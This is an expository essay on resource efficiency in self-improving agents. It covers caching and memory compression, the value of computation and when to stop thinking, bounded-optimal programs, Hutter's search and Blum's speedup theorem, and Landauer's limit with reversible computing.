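The agent should leave the result uncompressed if it needs the result more often than every 20 seconds, delete it if it needs it less often than every 380 seconds, and store the compressed version in between. Compression makes it worth keeping some results that the agent would otherwise delete after 200 seconds.

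Gray and Putzolu's 1985 report gives a similar rule: it is worth using five bytes of memory to save one instruction per second. They applied it to a yes-or-no flag that the operating system checks 1,000 times a second. Packing eight flags into a byte saves memory but adds an instruction to every check. Unpacked flags for 100 processes take about 90 more bytes but save 1,000 instructions per second, which are worth 5,000 bytes, so the flags should stay unpacked. The title of the version published in 1987 refers to a "10 byte rule", under which the same saving is worth 10,000 bytes.

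In his Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro suggested that a self-improving system could keep data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, a smaller and faster memory close to the processor. This may save time as well as space, because the connection between the two can carry only so much data per second. At 10 gigabytes per second, moving one gigabyte takes 0.1 seconds. Moving the same data at half the size takes 0.05 seconds, so compression saves time if unpacking adds less than 0.05 seconds.

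Omohundro underestimated people when he thought this would be so complicated that no human programmer would do it. *IBEX* (2026) presents a hardware design for compressed memory and cites several earlier designs for compressing main memory and caches.

Compressing data takes time too, but an agent has to do it only once. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) describes a method that takes about 2.35 seconds to compress a language model's stored context and then speeds up every later token. If the method saves 5 milliseconds per token, it makes up the compression time after 470 tokens. It also frees memory immediately, so it may be worthwhile for shorter replies when memory is scarce.

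### What to forget

The codes for the four questions lose no information, but an agent can save more memory by discarding details. Omohundro treated memories as useful only for helping the agent make better decisions later. If meeting a tiger taught an agent something that could save its life next time, it should keep that memory in full. It should compress less important memories, combine still less important ones into a general model, and forget the least useful ones.

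The table illustrates this scale with invented numbers. Each form of storage uses resources and loses a fixed share of the memory's value. That value is the probability that the memory will matter, multiplied by how much it would then help. If a memory about tigers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the agent from a loss of a million units, it is worth 1,000 units.

| Form of storage | Cost of storage | Share of value lost | Total for a memory worth 1,000 | Worth 20 | Worth 5 | Worth 1 |
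|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10 | 0% | **10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compressed record | 4 | 10% | 104 | **6** | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Part of a general model | 1 | 40% | 401 | 9 | **3** | 1.4 |
| Forgotten | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | **1** |

The agent chooses the form with the lowest total, shown in bold. It keeps the tiger memory in full, even though it will probably never use it. A cache that deleted the least recently used record first would delete this memory early, perhaps to make room for a record that the agent uses daily but could easily replace.

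Omohundro's scale requires the agent to judge how useful a memory will be, which is often hard, and forgetting is difficult to undo. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), which analyses memory in language models and agents as a trade between space and lost detail, recommends keeping the original records in storage that uses few resources and summarising only what proves reusable. It also points out that consulting a language model about what to keep can use up much of the saving. In the table, full storage uses only 6 units more than compressed storage, so the agent should not try to decide between them if deciding takes 7 units of computing.

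### Short words and useful theorems

Omohundro applied the same reasoning to language, arguing that common ideas should have short words, just as the common question A has the shortest code. He cited studies of language change in which common ideas gradually get shorter phrases and eventually single words, while words for less common ideas fall out of use.

But when delay is harmful, code lengths should depend on the harm as well as on frequency. Suppose message D is a tiger warning, and each bit of delay does ten times as much harm as it does with the other messages. D should get the 1-bit code, A should get 2 bits, and B and C should get 3 each. The average message is now 2.25 bits long instead of 1.75, but the total harm from delay falls by about a third.

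An agent can use the caching rule to decide which theorems to remember. If the memory a theorem occupies is worth 0.01 seconds of computing time per second, a theorem that took an hour to prove is worth keeping when the agent will use it again within 100 hours. If the theorem's statement is short enough to need only a thousandth of that memory, it is worth keeping for more than eleven years. An agent that trusts its earlier work can therefore delete a long proof and keep the result. However, each stored theorem also lengthens the search for a useful one, so even a short theorem can be too trivial to store.

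### Why an agent cannot confirm that compression is complete

The best compression of some data is the shortest program that prints it, and the length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. An agent can show that data is compressible by finding a program shorter than the data, but no general procedure can confirm that a program is the shortest.

To see why, suppose a checking program 1 million bits long can confirm that no program shorter than a given string prints that string, and is never wrong. A second program could run the checker on all strings of 2 million bits, alternating among them so that one endless check doesn't hold up the others, and print the first string the checker confirms. This second program consists of the checker and a few more instructions, so it is only a little over 1 million bits long. If it ever printed a string, it would be a shorter program for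 that string, and the checker would be wrong. The checker can therefore never confirm any string of 2 million bits.

Yet some of those strings have no shorter program, because there are more strings of 2 million bits than there are shorter programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. The agent may well be storing a string that has no shorter program without being able to prove it.

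The agent can't solve the problem by trying every shorter program, because some never stop and it can't always tell these from slow ones. A time limit on each program ensures that the search ends, but there are about 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number.

A compressor that only counts how often each digit occurs finds no pattern in a million digits of pi, but a short program can print them all. An agent that has never heard of pi might search for a long time before finding that program. It cannot know in advance whether the search will succeed, so it has to estimate the chance and stop when further searching is likely to use resources worth more than the memory it would save. If it finds the program but uses the digits often, it should still store them, because the program takes time to run.

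## Improving algorithms, and when to stop improving them

Looking for a faster algorithm or a shorter way to store the digits of pi takes computing time. If the chess robot spends a second rewriting its search program, it can't spend that second choosing a move or deciding how to search for one. To divide its time well, it needs to know how much it would gain from more thinking.

### The value of computation

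Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability, so its expected value is 8. An agent that chooses at once takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it takes B when B is worth 16 and A otherwise, for an average of

0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13

Working out B's worth therefore raises the expected result by 3, so the agent should do it only if the work uses resources worth less than 3.

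The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the utility lost by doing the thinking. Suppose an agent would choose action A now, and a further calculation would improve its decision by an expected 3 units of utility. If doing the calculation loses 2 units, the value of the calculation is 1, so the agent should do it before choosing. If it loses 4 units, the value is −1, and the agent should take A at once.

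In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and resources that deliberation uses. In the 1980s the computer scientist Eric Horvitz studied flexible algorithms, whose answers improve the longer they run, so that a program can stop when a better answer is no longer worth the wait. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed a rule for choosing computations by their value. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it, the agent carries out the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats until no computation has a positive value, at which point it acts.

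A computation is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can only run a quick check on B, which is right 80 per cent of the time. After a favourable result, B has an expected value of 12.8, so the agent takes it. With the check, the agent's average result is 11.4, and the check is worth up to 1.4. A check that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing by itself, because a favourable result raises B's expected value to only 9.6 and the agent still takes A.

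Running two independent 60 per cent checks raises the average result by 0.28, because both are favourable 26 per cent of the time and B's expected value is then about 11.1. An agent that valued each check separately would never run the first. Russell and Wefald's definition avoids this mistake by including in a computation's value the benefit of whatever the agent would best do next, minus the utility lost in doing it.

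*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats the result of thinking as internal information, so the same arithmetic applies to thinking and to gathering evidence. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first has a 1/8 chance of gold worth 5, the second a 1/2 chance of silver worth 3, and the third a 1/2 chance of copper worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which has an expected value of 1.5.

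The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The gold test is right 14 times in 15, and the other two are always right. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, it should test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver, so a copper test could not change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan has an expected value of about 2.28, so the tests add 0.78.

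### Deciding how long to think

The robot also needs time to find this plan. It could first decide how long to spend comparing plans, but that decision would take time too, and so would deciding how long to spend on it. If every decision about thinking requires an earlier one, it seems that the robot can never start.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a version of this problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected-utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or if this would "entail paradox".

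Omohundro told his Stanford audience that the regress ends because acting eventually has a higher expected utility than thinking further. The choice between A and B supports his claim. Thinking about the options, or about how to think about them, can add at most 3 to the expected result. If each step of thought subtracts at least 0.1 from the result, an agent that thinks for more than 30 steps on average does worse than one that chooses A immediately.

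This argument shows that the agent should stop improving its algorithms at some point, but not when. To find the best stopping point, the agent has to estimate the value of the next step, and making that estimate is itself a step. Omohundro's answer works if the agent already has good estimates that take almost no resources to consult.

Lipman treated the problem more formally. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. Lipman treats both answers as possible from the agent's point of view, although one is logically impossible, and the agent rules that one out by computing.

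The agent's options now include testing the number. If it doesn't know how long the test would take, they also include finding out, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms. Each new option can bring new uncertainty, which can in turn add more options. Lipman asked whether the list can be complete, meaning that it contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. He proved that such a list exists, but its construction may have to continue beyond all the finite steps, as ω comes after all the finite numbers.

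The economist who models the agent, not the agent itself, goes through this construction to describe everything the agent could choose. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes the option that looks best to it, without any further decision about how to choose.

We can therefore suppose, without contradiction, that an agent with limited reasoning chooses what it perceives as the best way to decide. But its perception can be badly wrong. An agent that believes most 500-digit numbers are prime, and that testing one takes a century, will take the $100, although fewer than one such number in a thousand is prime. In Lipman's model, this would be the best choice the agent could perceive, and the proof does not guarantee that its perceptions are accurate.

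Even an agent with accurate perceptions may find it hard to plan its thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has five hours to improve its delivery truck routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would improve each city's routes. In five hours it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it could save 4 by spending them all on the third city, a change of plan it couldn't discover by asking where the next few minutes would help most.

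Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing the time is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of cities grows. Their proof does not rule out practical methods when the numbers involved are small. Choosing which option to examine first, as the digging robot must, is at least as hard. Dividing the time becomes easy if each extra hour yields less than the one before, because the company can then apply the resource balance principle. But many algorithms need a setup phase that yields nothing, and some improve quickly again after they switch methods.

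One response to the regress is to accept that the agent's highest-level decision to stop thinking may not be the best one. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) takes this approach and calls the regress "Hamlet's problem". A chess program can do this by always using a thirtieth of its remaining time on the next move, without checking whether a thirtieth is ideal.

A program with such a habit might still behave as if it weighed the cost of thinking against the benefit. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) examined the conditions an agent's reasoning must meet for this description to fit its decision to stop. They called the conditions "weak and intuitive" in a working paper of the same title, though the published version also discusses behaviour that the conditions don't cover. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) lists this among several models in which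 an agent trades a better decision against the cost of reaching it. It also reports the economist Roy Radner's distinction between adding such costs to ordinary optimisation and departing from optimisation altogether. Omohundro's answer does the former, so the agent still has to solve an optimisation problem, often a harder one.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments where the agent will work. In symbols, the best program is

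l* = argmax V(*l*, M, E), over all programs *l* that machine M can run

where E is the set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running the program in them. Thinking time needs no separate charge, because the world carries on while the program thinks.

For example, a chess program could search every line of play to the end and choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that this might take 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores the most points on a given computer under tournament rules. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected score.

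Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, with figures from one of their smaller examples. Each procedure has a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its result. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The table shows what the machine can expect from each procedure alone.

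| Arrival of the next letter | 2-second procedure | 5-second procedure | 7-second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exactly 4 s | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After exactly 6 s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After exactly 8 s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| At any moment within 10 s, all equally likely | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When the arrival time is uncertain, the 5-second procedure is best, although the machine would have time to finish the more accurate one on 30 per cent of letters. Running the 2-second procedure first gives the machine a fallback result but delays the better one, and the expected value is again 0.25. If the machine has no deadline but loses a fixed amount of value *c* for each second it runs, the best program runs the single procedure for which quality minus *c* times running time is highest.

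Russell and Subramanian also designed a program for a machine whose deadlines are unknown. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the sorting example, on a machine four times as fast, it finishes the most accurate procedure after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its result is at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine. Not knowing the deadlines is therefore no worse than running the machine at a quarter of its speed. But if there is no deadline and only a penalty for time, the designer also has to give the program a target quality at which to stop.

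The definition doesn't count the time needed to find the best program. This makes sense for a mail sorter, because engineers design it before it starts work. A self-improving agent has to search for a better program itself, which takes time from its other activities. Russell and Subramanian found the best programs only for very simple machines and expected the task to be difficult for more complex ones. They also noted that an agent that keeps learning may have no single best program if its memory is too small. Such an agent would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

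### From constant action to full rationality

In 2012 Omohundro defined "rationally-shaped systems" in a similar way. A shaper with utility function U and beliefs P chooses a system from a class C of computationally limited designs. Each design has an internal state *x*, a rule T for updating the state after each sensation S, and a rule A for choosing an action from the state. The shaper chooses the rules A and T that maximise

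Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

Omohundro's shapers include evolution, which shapes organisms to survive and replicate, and AI researchers, who shape programs to behave as they want. He assumed that the shaper is fully rational, although neither evolution nor a researcher is. Russell and Subramanian asked which program is best on one machine, whereas Omohundro asked how the best design changes as the shaper has more computing power to use. For each of the four simplest designs, he gave an environment in which that design is already the best possible.

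| Design | How it chooses | Environment in which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | It always does the same thing | A line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right end |
| Stimulus and response | It looks up its current sensation in a table | A grid with a reward at the centre and punishments at the edges, where the system senses whether each coordinate is negative, zero or positive |
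| Simple learning | It learns a few unknown quantities | Two levers that pay at unknown rates |
| Deliberation | It builds models and reasons about them | One of several complex environments, when its memory can't hold full instructions for them all |

On the line, a system that always moves left can't do better by thinking. The grid has nine possible sensations, so the system can look up which way to go in a table with nine entries. A planner with a map would use more resources to reach the same square.

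The levers show when learning is worthwhile. Suppose one lever yields 1 unit on every pull and the other yields nothing, and the shaper doesn't know which is which. A system that always pulls the same lever gets an average of N/2 units from N pulls. A system that switches if its first pull yields nothing averages N − 1/2 units. Learning therefore adds (N − 1)/2 units. If the extra memory and computing use up 10 units, the shaper should build the learner only if the system will pull a lever more than 21 times.

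Deliberation saves memory in Omohundro's example. Suppose there are 50 possible environments, and each needs 10 units of memory for full instructions or 1 unit for a compressed description. Full instructions for all of them would take 500 units. A system with 60 units can store the 50 descriptions, find out which environment it is in, delete the other 49 and work out full instructions for only that one.

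Omohundro expected that it would become worthwhile for a system with more computing and a long enough life to model and improve parts of its own reasoning. A self-improving system can redesign every part of itself. Once a system has enough computing to carry out the full expected-utility calculation, more computing adds nothing.

Omohundro expected each extra unit of computing to add less utility than the one before. A shaper should stop adding computing when the resources for the next unit would add more utility elsewhere. This point may come very early. He used this to explain why animals of such different intelligence coexist. In a simple enough niche, an insect's small brain can be a better use of resources than a mammal's large one.

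An efficient shaper will build many systems that cannot improve themselves, because the ability would take more resources than it was worth. We should not expect to find an efficiency drive in these systems. They may use resources very well, but only because their shaper designed them that way. The grid walker, for example, doesn't need a better algorithm and will never search for one.

### A nearly fastest program for every problem

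An agent that does have reason to look for better algorithms might want a general method of finding them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes one. It starts with a known program for a problem, which may be very slow, or with a precise specification of the answer. It then does three jobs in parallel:

1. With 10 per cent of its time, it goes through all possible proofs, looking for those that show that some program always gives the right answer within a stated time limit.
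2. With another 10 per cent, it calculates these time limits for the input it has received.
3. With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the program with the lowest time limit so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

For any program *p* with such a proof, Hutter's algorithm solves the problem for an input *x* in a time of at most

5 × t(*x*) + *d* × (time needed to calculate t(*x*)) + *c*

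where t(*x*) is the time limit for *p*, and *c* and *d* depend on *p* but not on the input. For large inputs the first term usually dominates, so the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that has a proof and an easily calculated time limit. Nobody has to know that program in advance.

The factor of five comes from the third job. If the fastest program needs *t* steps, the algorithm may allot up to 2*t* steps to the run in which it finishes. The earlier, shorter runs add fewer than 2*t* steps, for a total of less than 4*t*. Since the third job gets 80 per cent of the time, the whole algorithm takes up to 4*t*/0.8 = 5*t*.

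*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) presents Hutter's algorithm as an improvement on Levin search. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives longer programs a smaller share of the time and checks their answers. It can take 2^L times as long as the best program, where L is that program's length in bits. Hutter's algorithm searches through proofs instead, and so turns most of this multiplier into the constant *c*, which doesn't grow with the input.

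But *c* is still enormous. It is at least proportional to 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is now the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, this is about 10^32 steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take more than three million years. Useful proofs are much longer, so finding them would take longer still.

Hutter pointed out that an agent with many inputs to process can remember where its search for proofs stopped, so it does most of this computation only once. That would help an agent with an unlimited future. The break-even rule implies that any other agent should use a known program. Hutter's algorithm also doesn't apply to problems without a precise specification, such as writing a persuasive letter.

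Omohundro acknowledged that the result isn't directly practical but valued it as a framework for self-improvement, because the algorithm spends most of its time running the best program it has and the rest looking for a better one. The algorithm keeps these shares fixed, but an efficient agent would search more when it had a promising lead.

### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's algorithm excludes programs without a proof. If it didn't, there might be no fastest program for it to approach. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For example, there is a problem for which any program that solves it can be replaced by another that takes at most half as long on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem holds for any computable speed-up, however large.

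Blum's theorem doesn't show that an agent can keep improving its algorithms for ever. As Hutter describes the result, the programs in a sequence of ever-faster programs get larger, and no algorithm can generate the sequence. An agent with limited memory will eventually have no room for the next program. Each program can also be slower than the one before on finitely many inputs, and these may include every input the agent will ever meet. The theorem proves only that problems with such sequences exist, and gives no reason to think that a task the agent cares about is one of them.

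Even when the fastest method for large inputs is known, it can be a poor choice for smaller ones. The standard way to multiply two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations. Volker Strassen's method takes *c* × *n*^2.81, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 10, Strassen's method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 4,800 rows. Hutter wrote in 2002 that the constant was too large for the method to help at any practical size. He asked whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes.

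### Why there is no perfect optimiser

A perfect optimiser would take any program and return the fastest program that always gives the same output, if there is one. Nobody can build such an optimiser, because it would solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Let P be any program, and let Q be a program that takes a whole number *n*, runs P for *n* steps and prints 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If P never stops, Q always prints 0, and the fastest equivalent program prints 0 at once without reading *n*. If P does stop, any program equivalent to Q has to read *n*, because the answer depends on it. So one could find out whether P ever stops by giving Q to the perfect optimiser, running the program it returned and checking whether that program read *n* before printing. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

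The same argument shows that no program can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. Such a program could compare Q with a program that always prints 0. This is why Hutter's algorithm relies on proofs of equivalence.

Real optimisers make only changes that they can show to be safe, and they miss others. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) considers such an optimiser working on its own code. To use illustrative figures, it might become 20 per cent faster in the first round and 3 per cent faster in the second, and gain nothing after a few more. By the break-even rule, the first round would be worth up to a sixth of the remaining computing time and the second less than 3 per cent. When the gains stop, the optimiser has reached a program that it can't improve, but another optimiser might still find a faster one.

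### What "maximal efficiency" can mean

An agent with a fixed memory, a definite set of tasks and a limited time to do them is maximally efficient if it runs a bounded-optimal program. Despite undecidability, it could in principle find such a program by testing every program on every task for the full time allowed. But even an 8-megabyte machine has 2^67,108,864 programs to test, so the search would use far more resources than the best program could save.

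Blum's speedup theorem shows that, on a machine with unlimited memory, there may be no fastest program for a task. Where one exists, no general method can always find it.

In practice, an agent can aim only to stop searching at the right time. Suppose each attempt to find a better algorithm uses 10 units of compute, and success would raise output per unit by 10 per cent. An agent with 1,000 units left should make another attempt if the chance of success is above about 1 in 10. An agent with a million units left should continue until the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Stopping can be the right decision even if the next attempt would have succeeded.

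## Energy use, reversible computation and slow operation

Two machines can run the same algorithm and use very different amounts of energy, so an agent that has stopped looking for better algorithms may still gain by changing how its hardware carries out each step. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that many people who study the ultimate limits of hardware consider power the main limiting resource. But physics sets a minimum energy only for steps that erase information, and an agent can avoid most erasing by using more time and memory.

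### Why erasing a bit releases heat

To erase a bit is to put a memory into a standard state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible starting points then lead to one result. The known laws of physics don't allow this for a complete system, because they never turn two different states into the same state. As Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, explain, a computer that "erases" a bit only moves it into the random motion of atoms in the machine and its surroundings, where nobody can read it. The energy this takes follows in four steps:

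1. Suppose the surroundings could be in any of N microscopic states before the erasure. Afterwards they must have at least 2N possible states, N for an erased 0 and N for an erased 1.
2. The entropy of the surroundings is the natural logarithm of this number, so it rises by ln(2N) − ln N = ln 2.
3. Temperature is, by definition, the energy a system must absorb for each unit of added entropy. In ordinary units this energy is kT, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.
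4. The surroundings must therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules

This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961.

A memory made of one gas molecule shows where the heat comes from. A partition divides a box in half, and the molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, the agent removes the partition and slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work. The molecule passes this energy to the walls as heat.

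An agent that knows which half the molecule is in can do the opposite, letting the molecule push the piston outwards and gaining kT ln 2 of work. This seems to give work for nothing, which is the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that extracts work by observing molecules. The physicist Charles Bennett answered that the demon has to record what it sees and must erase that record before reusing the memory. Erasing it takes at least as much energy as the demon gained.

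Cooling the chips doesn't help an agent get below the limit. Frank and Knight point out that T is the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. A memory at 30 kelvin can release a tenth as much heat as one at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator has to add nine times that much energy to move the heat into a room at 300 kelvin. A machine that could send its heat straight into space, where the background radiation is at about 3 kelvin, would need only about 3 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

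### Testing the limit

Nobody tested the principle for half a century, partly because the heat is so small. Researchers now track a tiny particle and calculate the heat from its path and the forces on it, rather than measuring the heat directly. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) derives this calculation from the conservation of energy.

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two wells where the bead tended to stay. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT over one second, applied a steadily growing force towards the right, and then raised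 the barrier again. They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. As the cycles got slower, the average heat released fell towards Landauer's limit, with the excess inversely proportional to the cycle's duration. Single cycles sometimes released less heat than the limit, because the water's random motion pushed the bead in the intended direction.

But the bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95 per cent of the time, and incomplete erasure has a lower limit. For a success rate *r*, Bérut and colleagues give it as

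kT × [ln 2 + *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)]

Erasing a bit with a 95 per cent chance of success takes at least 0.49 kT of energy, compared with 0.69 kT for error-free erasure, so an agent that can tolerate some errors in its memory can erase it with less energy. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, examined how heat and errors are related in a micromechanical device.

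Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera tracked a particle 200 nanometres across, and every 10 milliseconds a computer applied the electric force that a pair of wells separated by a 13 kT barrier would exert on it. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the 0.69 kT that theory predicts. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could then end in either well, so nothing was erased, and the work fell to 0.05 kT. This is strong evidence that the work remaining in a very slow cycle comes from erasing rather than from moving the barrier.

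Faster erasure took more energy. By their fit, a cycle of about 15 seconds took 2.1 kT, three times the limit. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, erased a bit much faster, using a tiny vibrating beam that stores the bit as an upward or downward deflection. By their fit, an erasure lasting ten of the beam's oscillations, about 9 milliseconds, takes roughly 1.1 kT. In erasures shorter than about two oscillations, the beam has no time to pass its heat to the air, so it warms up, and the ideal minimum rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT.

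Barros and colleagues also used a machine-learning program to search for better ways to move the wells. In an earlier test of erasures lasting one oscillation, such a program had cut the work to a quarter of what a simple procedure needed. An agent can therefore sometimes save energy through better control without taking more time.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes experiments with wells of unequal shape, in which the work of erasure can fall below kT ln 2 even on average. Erasing into the wider well takes less work because the particle has more possible positions at the end. An agent gains nothing from this in the long run, since returning the particle to the narrow well takes correspondingly more work.

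These figures all exclude the energy used by the equipment. At its lowest setting of 15 milliwatts, the laser that held the glass bead delivered about 5 × 10^18 times Landauer's limit every second. The experiments support the principle, but using these setups as memories would not save energy.

### Computing forward, copying and computing backward

Ordinary computers erase information all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and they can't be recovered from the output alone.

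A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate acts on three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. It leaves *a* and *b* alone and flips *c* if both are 1. If *c* starts at 0, it ends as the AND of *a* and *b*. Applying the gate again restores all three bits to their original values.

*Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, reports a measurement in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT wasted only 0.01 kT, far below Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Irreversible operations wasted far more than the limit.

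However, a long reversible computation fills the memory with intermediate results. If the agent erased them at the end, it would only have postponed the heat. In 1973 Bennett found a way to remove them without erasing:

1. Run the program forward with reversible steps, keeping a record of everything it would normally overwrite.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backward, which undoes each step and leaves the input and the copied answer.

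Suppose a program takes a million steps, overwrites one bit at each and produces a 20-bit answer. An ordinary computer must release at least 2.9 × 10^-15 joules of heat. With Bennett's method, the agent has to erase only the 20-bit answer once it is no longer needed, which releases at least 5.7 × 10^-20 joules. But the computer takes two million steps and needs about a million extra bits of memory when it starts running backwards.

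Omohundro described the copying as "the entropically costly part". More exactly, copying into blank memory need not release any heat, and the agent uses the energy when it clears that memory for another answer. The method also assumes that the computation has a fixed input and an end. The economist Hanson (1992) argued in *Reversible Agents* that an agent that keeps sensing and acting uses further energy.

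### Saving memory with checkpoints

In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs much less memory. The agent divides the program into segments and stores a checkpoint, a copy of the program's state, at the end of some of them. To create a checkpoint, it runs one segment forward from the previous checkpoint, copies the resulting state and runs the segment backward. It can clear a checkpoint by the same procedure, because recomputing the state lets it cancel the stored copy instead of erasing it.

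To clear a checkpoint, the agent therefore needs the one before it, which it may have to recreate. The table shows the order of work for eight segments.

| Segment runs | What the agent does | Checkpoints left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Creates 1, creates 2, clears 1 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | Creates 3, creates 4, clears 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 7 to 9 | Recreates 1, clears 2, clears 1 | 4 |
| 10 to 18 | Does the same for segments 5 to 8, starting from 4 | 4 and 8 |
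| 19 to 27 | Repeats the first nine runs in reverse, which clears 4 | 8 |

The agent finishes after 27 segment runs, holding only the input and the answer (checkpoint 8). It never holds more than four checkpoints at once, not counting the input.

To compare the methods, we assume that each segment has 1,000 steps, each step leaves one unit of record, and a checkpoint takes 100 units. We leave out the input, the working memory and copying time.

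| Method | Steps | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing, with erasing | 8,000 | 0 units |
| Forward, copy, backward | 16,000 | 8,100 units |
| Checkpoints | 54,000 | 1,400 units |

The checkpoint method takes 54,000 steps because each of the 27 runs goes forward and backward. With 2^n segments it needs 3^n runs and n + 1 checkpoints, so 1,024 segments take 59,049 runs but only 11 checkpoints. The agent can also use more checkpoints to reduce the number of runs. If it treats the 1,024 segments as 32 groups of 32, it needs 3,969 runs and 63 checkpoints.

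Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, compare Bennett's method with one that needs hardly any extra memory but takes exponential time. They prove that intermediate methods exist, so an agent can also choose one that uses less memory than Bennett's and less time than the other.

Extra steps can use up the energy that the agent hoped to save. Suppose an ordinary step releases *e* joules by erasing and *f* joules by friction or electrical resistance. A reversible step releases only *f*, but the basic method takes twice as many steps, so it saves energy only if

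2*f* < *e* + *f*

which means that *f* must be less than *e*. The checkpoint method takes 6.75 times as many steps in the example, so *f* must be below about 17 per cent of *e*. Reversible computing is therefore worthwhile only on hardware that wastes little energy per step.

### Why slow operation wastes less energy

Computer circuits represent a bit by the electric charge on a small part of the circuit. If that part has capacitance C and is charged to voltage V, it stores ½CV² of energy. An ordinary chip charges it by connecting it suddenly to the power supply. The supply delivers CV² of energy, half of which turns into heat in the circuit's resistance during charging and the other half when the chip discharges that part.

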